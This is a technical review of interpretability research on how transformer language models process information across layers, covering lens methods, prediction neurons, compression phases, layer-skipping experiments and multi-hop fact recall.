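A word like "shenanigans" takes up several tokens, so a model has to combine them before it can use the word. Each attention sublayer contains several heads, each with its own pattern of attention over the tokens. Lad and colleagues looked for heads that combine tokens this way by comparing 16-token sequences that end in a four-token word with sequences that don't. In Pythia-2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token, attending most strongly to the first. The head shows no such pattern on the control sequences. More generally, heads in early layers put a large share of their attention on the preceding few tokens, and this share declines with depth.

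For the feature stage, they trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to tell from the residual stream whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In all five model families they tested, the probes' accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. The peak is only slightly above 60 per cent on a yes-or-no question, so even the best probes recover word meaning weakly.

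Over the same layers, the logit lens gives predictions with high entropy. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token is certain and about 10 bits when a thousand tokens are equally likely. Lad and colleagues infer that the middle layers hold meaningful features but have not yet turned them into predictions. The probe result supports the claim that the features are there. The claim that predictions have not yet formed is less secure, because the logit lens can miss a prediction that is already present.

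### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

From about the middle of the stack, both the entropy and the KL divergence from the final prediction fall steadily. Lad and colleagues connect this with particular neurons in the MLPs. An MLP sublayer has thousands of neurons, and each one adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation $a_i$. Leaving aside the final normalisation, its direct effect on the logits is

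$$a_i\,W_U w_i,$$

so the product $W_U w_i$ lists how much the neuron raises or lowers each token in the vocabulary. For a prediction neuron, most entries are near zero and a few are large and positive. It might, for example, promote a group of words ending in "-ing". A suppression neuron has a few large negative entries instead. The classification uses two statistics of the list, kurtosis (how far extreme values dominate) and skew (which side they are on).

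Across 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle layers. They are most common at roughly 85 per cent of the depth and then become rarer, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. The KL divergence falls fastest where prediction neurons are increasing. These patterns match partly because the logit lens and the classification of neurons both use $W_U$. A layer that writes intermediate results for later layers, in directions that the output step does not use, would have few prediction neurons and would not improve the lens's prediction, however much computation it did.

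The name "ensembling" comes from the idea that the model combines the outputs of many such neurons to predict the next token. To test this, Lad and colleagues selected 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL and trained probes on their activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any of them alone, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. Useful evidence is therefore spread over many neurons. But the probes were trained only to detect "-ing" endings, and the model may not combine the neurons in the same way.

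### How the last layers adjust confidence

In all 16 models, the MLP outputs have the largest norms in the final layers, so these layers make large absolute changes to the residual stream. To see what these changes do, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five consecutive layers with each layer repeated once (5, 5, 6, 6 and so on), without retraining. Repeating layers from the second half of the stack made the final prediction more confident than the unmodified model's. Higher confidence does not by itself mean better predictions, but repeating layers at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth also raised benchmark scores.

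Final layers can make a model less confident as well. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes two kinds of neuron in the last layer that do this, with experiments on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M. One kind, the entropy neuron, adds a long vector to the stream in a direction that hardly affects the logits. The final normalisation then shrinks the whole stream, and all the logits shrink with it. Suppose only two candidates matter, with logits of 5 and 2.5. The first has a probability of 92 per cent. Halving both logits reduces this to 78 per cent but leaves the ranking unchanged.

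Token-frequency neurons shift the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. The less confident a model's output is, the closer it tends to be to those frequencies, which are a sensible fallback when the context provides little information. "Sharpening" is therefore too narrow a name for what the last layers do. A score based only on the top-ranked token misses much of this effect, because a neuron can correct the probabilities of every token without changing which one ranks first.

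### Early guesses and the lens that finds them

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens instead of the logit lens and found predictions in much earlier layers. They call their account "guess-then-refine". They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, gave the first part to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B or Llama3-8B, and decoded the top-ranked next token after every layer. They sorted these predictions by how common each token is.

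The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B they account for more than 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only 33 per cent after the last. The final prediction replaces about 80 per cent of these common-token guesses, and nearly all of the first-layer guesses that fall outside the hundred most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues explain that a common word is the best guess when a model has little context.

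It is harder to tell whether the guess comes from the model or the lens. The plain logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in early layers, and Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens being unable to decode those layers. But the tuned lens includes a bias vector $b_l$ that is the same for every input. Even if a layer's residual stream contained nothing useful, training would lead the lens to reproduce the model's average output, which ranks common tokens highest.

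They ran two checks for bias in the lens. The first showed that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does. The lens's training objective encourages this match whichever explanation is right, so the check does little to distinguish between the explanations. For the second, more informative check, they trained a new lens in which the weight of the token "the" in the loss was a thousand times smaller. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in Pythia-6.9B's early layers, so heavy training on that token can't be the whole explanation.

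Even an accurate reading shows only what a trained linear map can extract from the residual stream. Later layers may not use that information, and if they do, they may not be correcting an early guess. The 80 per cent figure is good evidence that early layers rarely determine the final token, but weaker evidence that later layers mainly revise a list of candidates.

### Collecting the options before choosing

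Gupta and colleagues tested one part of their account by causal patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. When a model answers multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the permitted answers rising to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the model's layers, and the model chooses among them only later. The permitted answers are the letters A to D for MMLU, an exam-style test, and "positive" and "negative" for SST, a sentiment test.

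In one experiment, researchers saved the residual stream at the answer position while a model worked on a sentiment question, then copied it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice MMLU question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they copied it at a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", even though the prompt was an MMLU question. The remaining layers can still retrieve the right set of answers from the rest of the prompt after an early copy, but past a certain depth they use the set already in the stream.

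The tuned lens predicted this switch well in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B it placed the switch too late, because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top tokens for sentiment questions, and a lower-case letter sometimes replaced an option in MMLU. The patching experiment gives good causal evidence that models fix the type of answer before they finish. But it measures only which set an answer belongs to, so it doesn't show how the later layers select an answer within the set. On the sentiment task, the lens shows "positive" ahead on average until the last layer, which could equally reflect a default answer or continued computation.

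### Why the first token of an answer settles latest

Facts whose answers span several tokens show a related pattern. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token reaches the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. When predicting the later tokens, the model can rely on a choice it has already made. For example, once it has written "New York", little work remains to predict "City".

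The averages come from different sets of questions, 409 for the first token and 924 for the third, and include only correct answers. In wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues found that the third token still emerged at an earlier layer than the first, but the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. So the finding about the order within an answer seems more reliable than the idea that longer answers are harder.

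Words with mainly grammatical functions settle earlier still. Determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5, against about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Here the early guesses complicate the measure. If the lens proposes "the" for most inputs and "the" happens to be right, the token counts as settled at once, even if the model only later has the context to justify it. Counting from the last time a token crosses the threshold gives the same order, but this doesn't remove the problem when a lucky guess stays on top throughout. (Whether problems that need more hops use more layers is a separate matter.)

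### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose three stages and a mechanism that separates them. In the first 20 per cent of the layers, attention mixes information broadly between tokens. Between 20 and 85 per cent of the way through the layers, mixing largely stops and the model's representations become compressed. In the last 15 per cent, attention shifts to nearby tokens and refines each position for prediction.

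Mixing stops because many attention heads are in effect switched off. At a certain layer, the residual stream vector of the special token that marks the beginning of a text becomes a thousand to ten thousand times longer. Many heads then put most of their attention weight on this token, a pattern known as an attention sink. There is almost nothing to copy from it, so these heads have little effect.

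To measure compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stack the streams of all tokens into a matrix and calculate how much of their total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of these shares is low when one direction dominates. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's stream, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The squared length along that direction is $M + \alpha R$. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix belongs to the direction with the greatest squared length, so

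$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R.$$

A very long first vector therefore forces the entropy down. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular to one another. If the first vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the entropy is about 0.02 bits. If all the vectors have equal length, it is almost 10 bits. The other 999 vectors are equally distinct in both cases, so low entropy in this sense doesn't show that the model has discarded information about ordinary tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that $\alpha R$ is small compared with $M$ throughout the compressed phase, so the long first vector causes most of the effect.

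There is strong evidence that the long vector causes the compression. In LLaMA3 8B, removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the initial token kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of letting it fall to 0.02, and attention sinks disappeared. In some models the long vector develops in several steps, and removing the compression required blocking all of them.

In both the three-stage account and that of Lad and colleagues, the ends of the stack differ from the middle and a change occurs near 85 per cent. Lad and colleagues' boundary at the middle of the stack has no direct counterpart in the three-stage account, though performance on generation tasks improves mostly in the latter half of the compressed phase. Lad and colleagues find early attention concentrated on nearby tokens and later attention less so, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe early attention as broad and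 late attention as local. Part of the difference may lie in the measures, since a head that spreads its weight evenly over the last 16 tokens is local by one and diffuse by the other. But the disagreement about the late layers makes attention range a poor way to define a stage.

### Sharp or gradual, general or particular

The start of the compressed phase is the only sharp boundary in this evidence. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M it comes at layer 5 for every input, and in the Pythia models it appears about 1,000 steps into a training run of 143,000. The prediction itself changes much more gradually. Prediction neurons become more common over many layers, and Lad and colleagues say that several stages can overlap within one layer and that individual tokens may take different routes.

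Lad and colleagues call the stages universal. The general order recurs across GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The details vary a good deal. The better Phi models have five to eight times the density of prediction and suppression neurons found in GPT-2. The mixing phase that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe lasts for a single layer in some models and a fifth of the layers in others. Lad and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. In the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), they offer the stages as a hypothesis for interpreting what happens at each depth.

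The stages may also depend on architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports that a baseline transformer follows the pattern of mixing, compression and refinement. It suggests that gated attention, in which the model learns to reduce the flow of information at every layer, may lessen or remove the need for a sharp compressed phase. If gating gives heads another way to do nothing, the attention sink becomes unnecessary. The compressed phase would then be one way to let heads do nothing rather than a necessary step in processing language.

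### Distinct jobs and short chains

Lad and colleagues also compared each layer's output before and after swapping it with a neighbour. In the second half of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B, an MLP moved by one place produced much the same update as before, nearly perpendicular to those of its neighbours. These MLPs appear to perform different computations that don't depend on each other's results, so they could run largely in parallel. Attention was less uniform, and in the second half of Pythia-1.4B its output depended more on the layer's position.

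In the feature-engineering stage, by contrast, an MLP moved one place earlier wrote an update that was closer to the one normally written at its new position than to the one it had written at its old position. Its output seems to depend on the state of the residual stream at that point, as refinement would require.

A model can therefore have specialised layers without having a long serial chain. Suppose each of the four stages needs the result of the one before, while the layers inside a stage work in parallel. The chain is then four steps long whether the model has 24 layers or 48, and the extra layers add features or votes. If each layer in the feature stage instead refines the previous layer's output, the chain could be much longer.

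## The view that the second half refines and does not compose

If the layers inside a stage work in parallel, bypassing one should barely change what the others do. Csordás and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They concluded that the first half of the stack gathers information and may build intermediate results, while the second half adjusts the next-token prediction through updates that depend little on one another. Most of their measurements use ten random problems from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found performance on it unusually sensitive to missing or reordered layers, and because solving a problem in several steps should require composition.

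### A sudden drop in the size of updates

Write $u_l = a_l + m_l$ for the whole update of layer $l$. The first measurement compares its length with that of the incoming stream:

$$r_l = \frac{\|u_l\|}{\|h_{l-1}\|}.$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio stays roughly level through the first half, drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is largest in the attention sublayers.

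Growth of the stream alone would make the ratio decline smoothly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which does not match either half of this curve. The measured ratio stays level through most of the first half, where the formula predicts a steep decline, and falls steeply near the middle, where the formula predicts almost no change.

The ratio of update length to stream length stays constant only if the updates grow in proportion to the stream. If each update is perpendicular to the stream and 0.3 times as long, the stream grows by about 54 per cent over ten layers, and the updates have to grow by the same percentage. Llama's updates grow roughly in proportion to the stream in the first half of the model, but more slowly than the stream in the second.

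Llama 3.1 8B and 405B show a similar drop. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the contribution of later layers is more stable, especially in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B seems to use all its layers, with the early ones contributing less than the late ones. Therefore, not every pre-norm transformer develops a sharp mid-stack drop.

### Erasing, writing and strengthening

Length doesn't show what an update does to the information already in the stream. For that, Csordás and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two:

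$$c_l = \frac{u_l\cdot h_{l-1}}{\|u_l\|\,\|h_{l-1}\|}.$$

In the preprint, a negative cosine is interpreted as a layer erasing features, a cosine of zero as writing new ones, and a positive cosine as strengthening existing ones. The first layer of Llama 3.1 70B has a cosine near zero, which the preprint attributes to bringing in context from neighbouring tokens. The cosine is then mostly positive for a short stretch, after which the layers in the rest of the first half tend to erase features. Near the middle, at about the same place as the drop in relative size, the cosine becomes positive and the layers begin to strengthen existing features. The cosine curves are similar in all the Llama and Qwen models in the preprint, including the Qwen models without a clear drop in relative size.

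Csordás and colleagues state two limits to this reading. First, models probably store more features than the stream has dimensions, so features have to share directions (superposition), and a cosine with the whole stream can't isolate any one of them. Second, when a layer strengthens or erases old features and writes new ones in the same update, the cosine doesn't show the new ones. Suppose an update adds 0.2 units along the stream and 1 unit in a new direction perpendicular to it. Its cosine is about +0.2, which would count as strengthening, yet 96 per cent of its squared length is new. A positive cosine in the second half therefore doesn't show that late layers have stopped writing new content.

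The cosine and the relative size are also linked, because an update that points along the stream makes it longer:

$$\|h_l\|^2 = \|h_{l-1}\|^2\,(1 + 2r_lc_l + r_l^2).$$

With $r_l = 0.2$, a cosine of −0.2 shortens the stream by 2 per cent and a cosine of +0.2 lengthens it by about 6 per cent. Once the cosine turns positive, the stream grows faster and later updates look smaller relative to it. This effect is gradual, so it can't explain a sudden drop, but it means the two curves are not independent evidence.

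### What changes when a layer is missing

The skipping experiment tests dependence between layers more directly. With $\bar{u}_l$ for the update that layer $l$ writes when an earlier layer $s$ is bypassed, Csordás and colleagues measure the effect of layer $s$ on layer $l$ as

$$E(s,l) = \max\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|},$$

where the maximum runs over all token positions and prompts. A value of 0 means that the later layer writes exactly what it would have written anyway, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original update. Calculating $E$ for every pair of layers gives a map with one cell per pair.

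Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changes the updates of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changes them much less. The effect of each skip on the prediction was also measured, as the Euclidean distance between the intact and altered output probabilities, $\|y-\bar{y}\|_2$, again taking the maximum. By this measure, late layers matter about as much as early ones. The prediction thus depends on late layers, even though they have little effect on one another's updates.

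Summaries of the work by Csordás and colleagues often omit its finding about current predictions. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2025) cites the work among the evidence that layers in the second half "contribute much less to the final output distribution" than those in the first. The abstract by Csordás and colleagues says that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on output predictions, but does not mention that this holds only for predictions at later positions and not for the current one.

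If even the maximum effect on later updates is small, the effect was small on every token in the ten problems, including any rare token that needed a long computation. But a large maximum change in the prediction shows only that the layer mattered on at least one token. When two candidates are tied at 50 per cent, a shift of one unit in the difference between their logits moves them to 73 and 27 per cent, a Euclidean distance of 0.33. A few such near-ties could make many layers look equally important even if their average effects differed.

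Late layers still depend on what the first half computes, since skipping an early layer changes their updates a good deal. If each layer in the first half used the result of the one below it, and the second half ran entirely in parallel, the serial chain would still be 41 steps long. The experiment is evidence against the second half adding another 39 steps, but it doesn't establish how long the chain in the first half is.

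### Effects on later tokens

In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to and including a chosen position in the text, and measured changes only after it. Any change they found must have travelled from earlier tokens to later ones through attention. The two halves differed much more in this version. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later computations, apart from some at the very top of the stack, and they affected later predictions far less than layers in the first half did. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half doesn't compute intermediate results for later tokens to reuse.

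The same contrast appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, relies somewhat more on every layer for later predictions, but the gap between the halves remains. The contrast also appears in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, but it is weaker.

In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers also have little effect on later tokens, but the early layers hardly build on what earlier layers computed at previous positions. They seem to accumulate information separately until around layer 40 of 64, where the model starts to combine it across positions. From then on, everything the earlier layers computed seems to matter. The division into a first half that integrates and a second half that refines therefore describes the Llama models better than Qwen.

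In the version published at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Csordás and colleagues added OLMo 2, a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and stated the main findings for Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 together. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the skipping and readout measurements to models trained on protein sequences and also finds that late layers have a weak effect on later computation. These results make it less likely that the pattern comes from something peculiar to English text or to one company's training recipe.

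### When the prediction takes shape

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to find out what the second half does. In Llama 3.1 70B, the KL divergence from the final prediction starts to fall near the middle of the stack, and the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's final top five starts to rise sharply. Both changes come at about the layer where the relative size drops, the cosine changes sign and the effect on later tokens fades.

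This agreement is the best evidence that something real changes at mid-depth, since a lens, a measure of length and an intervention are unlikely to all go wrong at the same layer by chance. The lens is the weakest evidence of what the change is, because a model that finished its reasoning early and spent twenty layers translating the result into vocabulary terms would produce the same curve as a model that kept revising its answer.

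In Llama, both lens measures improve over the second half, so late layers appear to change which tokens rank highest and how much probability they get.

### Maps of direct effects

Skipping a layer can affect another layer indirectly. If layer 10 feeds layer 20 and layer 20 feeds layer 30, bypassing layer 10 changes all three, even if layer 30 never reads what layer 10 wrote. To isolate direct links, Csordás and colleagues subtract one layer's update from the input of a later layer, measure how that later layer's own update changes, and don't pass the change any further:

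$$\frac{\|f_l(h_{l-1}) - f_l(h_{l-1} - u_s)\|}{\|f_l(h_{l-1})\|}.$$

The resulting maps are mostly dark, with a few bright spots. Each spot marks a layer that builds on a particular earlier layer, often one far below it. When the measurement covers only later tokens, the spots show mechanisms that span several layers and positions, similar to induction heads. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. This takes at least two serial steps, because an earlier layer must first record at each position which token came before it.

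These maps show that "does not compose" is too strong a description of the model as a whole, because the models do compose through sparse links between specific layers. Sparse links can still form a long chain, since a chain of ten steps needs only nine of them. A map full of faint links may contain no computation that anyone would call a step. In Qwen 3 32B, one layer reads from many earlier layers and moves most of their features to later tokens at once, which suggests a wide but short computation. Csordás and colleagues offer the method mainly for locating such mechanisms, and they don't count the steps in the longest chain.

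### Does a larger model do anything new?

Evidence from one model can't show what additional layers are for. Csordás and colleagues therefore compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. The two share a tokenizer, so they divide a text into the same tokens. For every pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map $W_{lm}$ to predict the larger model's stream after layer $l$ from the smaller model's stream after layer $m$, and scored it by the relative error

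$$\frac{\|h_l^{14B} - W_{lm}h_m^{1.5B}\|}{\|h_l^{14B}\|}.$$

That made 1,344 maps and took 80 GPU-days.

They reasoned that if the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should be hard to predict, and only about as many layers as the small model has should be predictable. Instead, the prediction errors formed a diagonal pattern, with layers of the large model easiest to predict from layers at the same relative depth in the small one. They conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched-out version of the small one, carrying out the same kind of computation in smaller steps. Liu and colleagues' Pythia result is consistent with this, since the deeper Pythia models spread a similar total amount of turning over more layers.

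The diagonal is evidence against the idea that the large model reproduces the small one in its first 28 layers and then adds 20 layers that do something else. It can't rule out new computation in general.

The error measures how well a map predicts the whole stream, most of which each layer inherits from the layers below. Suppose an update is a tenth as long as the stream and perpendicular to it. A map that predicts everything except that update misses all that the layer did, yet its error is only about 10 per cent. Gahtan and colleagues point out that neighbouring states stay nearly equal when updates are small relative to the stream, whatever the layers compute. The cosine between neighbouring states is about 0.954 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.965 in untrained copies with random weights. Maps between updates would be a sharper test than maps between whole streams.

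A small intermediate result could be missed for the same reason. If it accounts for 1 per cent of the stream's squared length, missing it entirely also gives a relative error of 10 per cent. Yet in the arithmetic toy, a single number of this kind is the only difference between a model that composes and one that doesn't.

Even perfect prediction would show only that two states contain similar information, not that the models computed it in the same way. A small model might look up 35 in a memorised table of sums and products, while a larger one adds first and then multiplies. A linear map could still convert one model's representation of 35 into the other's without error.

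Finally, some of the diagonal is to be expected even if the larger model does some extra work. Both models start with the same tokens and end with predictions of the same text, so their first and last layers have much in common. If each model moves gradually from one end to the other, layers at similar relative depths will tend to match best. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from a single family, and Csordás and colleagues say it needs repeating on different and deeper models.

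### How much of the later-token result is built in

A layer's update at one position can reach later positions only through attention in a higher layer. In an 80-layer model, 60 layers can read what layer 20 writes, 20 can read what layer 60 writes, and only one can read what layer 79 writes. No layer can read what layer 80 writes, so skipping layer 80 at earlier tokens has no effect on later ones, whatever the weights are. The output step, by contrast, reads the updates of all 80 layers at the current position. The architecture alone therefore causes some difference between a skipped layer's effect on the current prediction and its effect on later ones.

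Training probably also favors computing reusable intermediate results early, where many layers can use them. An update in layer 20 affects the loss at its own position and can affect the loss at many later ones, while an update near the top affects little beyond its own position. Even a model that composed a great deal would therefore probably compute its reusable results in lower layers and use the top layers for the current token. The later-token experiment thus gives good evidence about where reusable results are, but much less about how many steps went into computing them.

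Higher layers have fewer later layers to use their output, which explains the general decline towards the top but not the sharp change at mid-depth. Between layers 38 and 42, the number of later layers falls by less than 10 per cent, from 42 to 38. Layer 45 still has 35 layers above it, enough to build on its results many times over. Having fewer later layers reduces the number of cells the map has for each skipped layer, but it does not affect how bright each cell should be. For example, whether layer 50 responds to a change in layer 45 does not depend on how many layers follow layer 50.

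A fair comparison of cells should keep the distance between layers constant, because a change spreads by more routes the further it travels. For example, layer 45's effect on layer 50 should be compared with layer 25's effect on layer 30. If the later layer still had a weaker effect at equal distances, the trained weights would be responsible. Averaging each layer's effect over all later layers makes late layers look weaker, because the average includes longer distances for early layers.

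The shortage of readers doesn't affect the relative sizes or the cosines, because neither involves later layers. The special layers at the very top have the fewest readers but affect later tokens more than the layers below them do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the shortage were the explanation. The shortage also doesn't explain why late layers depend so little on each other at the current position, which is the strongest evidence that the second half doesn't compose.

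### Independent updates or small corrections

That evidence also has a gap, because a long chain of small corrections would give small values of $E$ too. A small value means that a layer's update would be nearly the same without one particular earlier layer. Suppose each late layer removes 5 per cent of the remaining prediction error. Forty such layers form a chain of forty steps and remove 87 per cent of the error. If one layer is missing, the error at every later layer is about 5 per cent larger, and so is that layer's update. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is close to what independent layers would give.

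Skipping many layers together would help to separate the two cases. With twenty of the forty layers missing, the updates of the remaining layers would be 2.8 times as large if the layers make successive corrections, and hardly different if they are independent. (Skipping so many layers would also give the remaining ones very unfamiliar inputs, so the result would need careful controls.)

"Refine" can describe either successive corrections or independent contributions. Greff and colleagues used it in the first sense. Csordás and colleagues call the late updates independent, which is closer to the toy's five multiplying layers, each separately pushing the output toward "35". On that reading, the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B refine the prediction only in the sense that it improves as their contributions add up. Their data fit this reading well, but skipping one layer at a time can't rule out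 many weak corrections made in sequence.

### Refining and wasting

Csordás and colleagues also suggest that models use their second half wastefully, because they seem to devote half their capacity to matching a probability distribution when only the few most probable tokens matter in practice. They add that if late operations are independent, all the information those operations need must be in the stream at once, so the width of the stream may be a bottleneck.

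The paper's own lens curves count against the first part of this argument. The overlap in the top five tokens rises through the second half, which suggests that the late layers help decide which few tokens are most probable. Pretraining also rewards more accurate probabilities, whether or not the ranking of tokens changes. For example, raising the probability of the correct next token from 50 to 60 per cent lowers the loss on that token by about 0.18.

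Small improvements also add up when a model writes a long answer. If each of 200 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, the answer is right 13 per cent of the time. Halving the chance of a mistake raises this to 37 per cent. The skipping experiments can't capture this gain because they keep the text fixed. When the model generates its own text, a late layer may change which token it writes, and that token then goes back in at the first layer and influences everything after it. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K depends strongly on middle and deep layers when the model has to generate its answers. This is evidence against the idea that those layers do nothing useful.

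Layers can be both useful and inefficient. Liu and colleagues describe averaging over similar layers as "inefficient yet robust". Calling the second half wasteful implies that the same layers could achieve more if the model used them differently. To establish that, researchers would need to find a model of similar size that composes more in its late layers and performs better, because measurements on the finished model alone can't show it. Csordás and colleagues began to explore such a comparison on a small scale with MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers at different depths.

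## The view that models do compute in successive steps

Csordás and colleagues' maps of Llama 3.1 70B show a few bright spots, each marking a layer that builds on a particular earlier one. For some links of this kind, researchers know what the earlier layer writes, how the later layer uses it, and how the answer changes when they replace the intermediate result. These cases are the best evidence that trained models chain results across layers.

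### Induction heads

If "Ada" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction head lets the model predict "Lovelace", even if the name was not in its training data. Elhage and colleagues traced how a pair of attention heads does this in small attention-only models with two layers.

Write $x_j$ for the token at position $j$, and treat each name as one token. In the lower layer, a previous-token head attends from every position $j$ to position $j-1$ and writes the identity of $x_{j-1}$ into the stream at $j$. The stream at "Lovelace" then contains a record that the token before it was "Ada". The induction head, in a higher layer, searches these records. Any attention head scores an earlier position by taking the dot product of a query vector, computed at the current position, and a key vector, computed at the earlier one. For the induction head, the score is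 roughly

$$s_{ij} = q(x_i)\cdot k(x_{j-1}),$$

which is large where $x_{j-1}$ matches the current token $x_i$. The head therefore attends to "Lovelace" and raises its logit.

In the bottom layer, the key at "Lovelace" depends only on that token and its position, so it doesn't indicate that the token follows "Ada". The two heads therefore form a serial chain by any definition, but the chain has only two steps, regardless of how many layers the model has.

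### Dallas, Texas and Austin

An induction head copies something already in the prompt, but recalling facts can require the model to supply an intermediate result itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". This is a two-hop question because the answer combines two facts. The model might first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt never mentions, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

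To test whether a model computes in successive steps, researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million features take over from the MLP neurons. A feature is a unit that is rarely active and often stands for one recognisable concept. For a single prompt, the researchers could then graph which features activate which others, and they grouped features with similar meanings by hand. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin". A shortcut that bypasses Texas also contributes to the answer.

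The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital-naming features largely unaffected, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the capital-naming features and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

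In their most direct test, they replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They found the California features by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Later layers must have looked up the capital of whichever state was represented. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

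Lindsey and colleagues present such cases as existence proofs. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Anthropic has not published the number of layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so nobody outside the company can say what fraction of the model's layers this chain uses.

Researchers have since found the same mechanism in open models. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" also makes Google's Gemma-3-4B-it answer "Sacramento". At the last token of the prompt, "Texas" becomes readable at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. At the word "Dallas", "Texas" is readable from about layer 7 with the paper's own lens but only at layer 22 with the logit lens, so the layer at which a hop appears to happen depends heavily on the lens used.

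In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *ADAG* (2026) steered a group of features labelled as the first token of capital cities. The model then answered "Texas", the result of the first hop alone, with a probability of 93.4 per cent. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Its automated method found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of the questions. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their strength raised it, even on questions the model had originally got wrong.

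### When the second hop comes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers at which each hop happens. They built 82,020 two-hop queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they discarded queries that it could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "the spouse of Imagine" or "the spouse of the performer", because it might be using a shortcut.

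They read the residual stream with Patchscopes. This method copies the stream from one layer and position into a second prompt, written to make the model describe a named thing, and lets the model continue writing. If the description names John Lennon, the copied state contained enough information to identify him. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked for the middle entity, read at the end of "the performer of Imagine", and for the answer, read at the last token of the query. These averages cover queries the model answered correctly. The last column covers queries it got wrong although it knew both facts separately.

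| Model | Layers | Middle entity appears | Answer appears | Failures that back-patching can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

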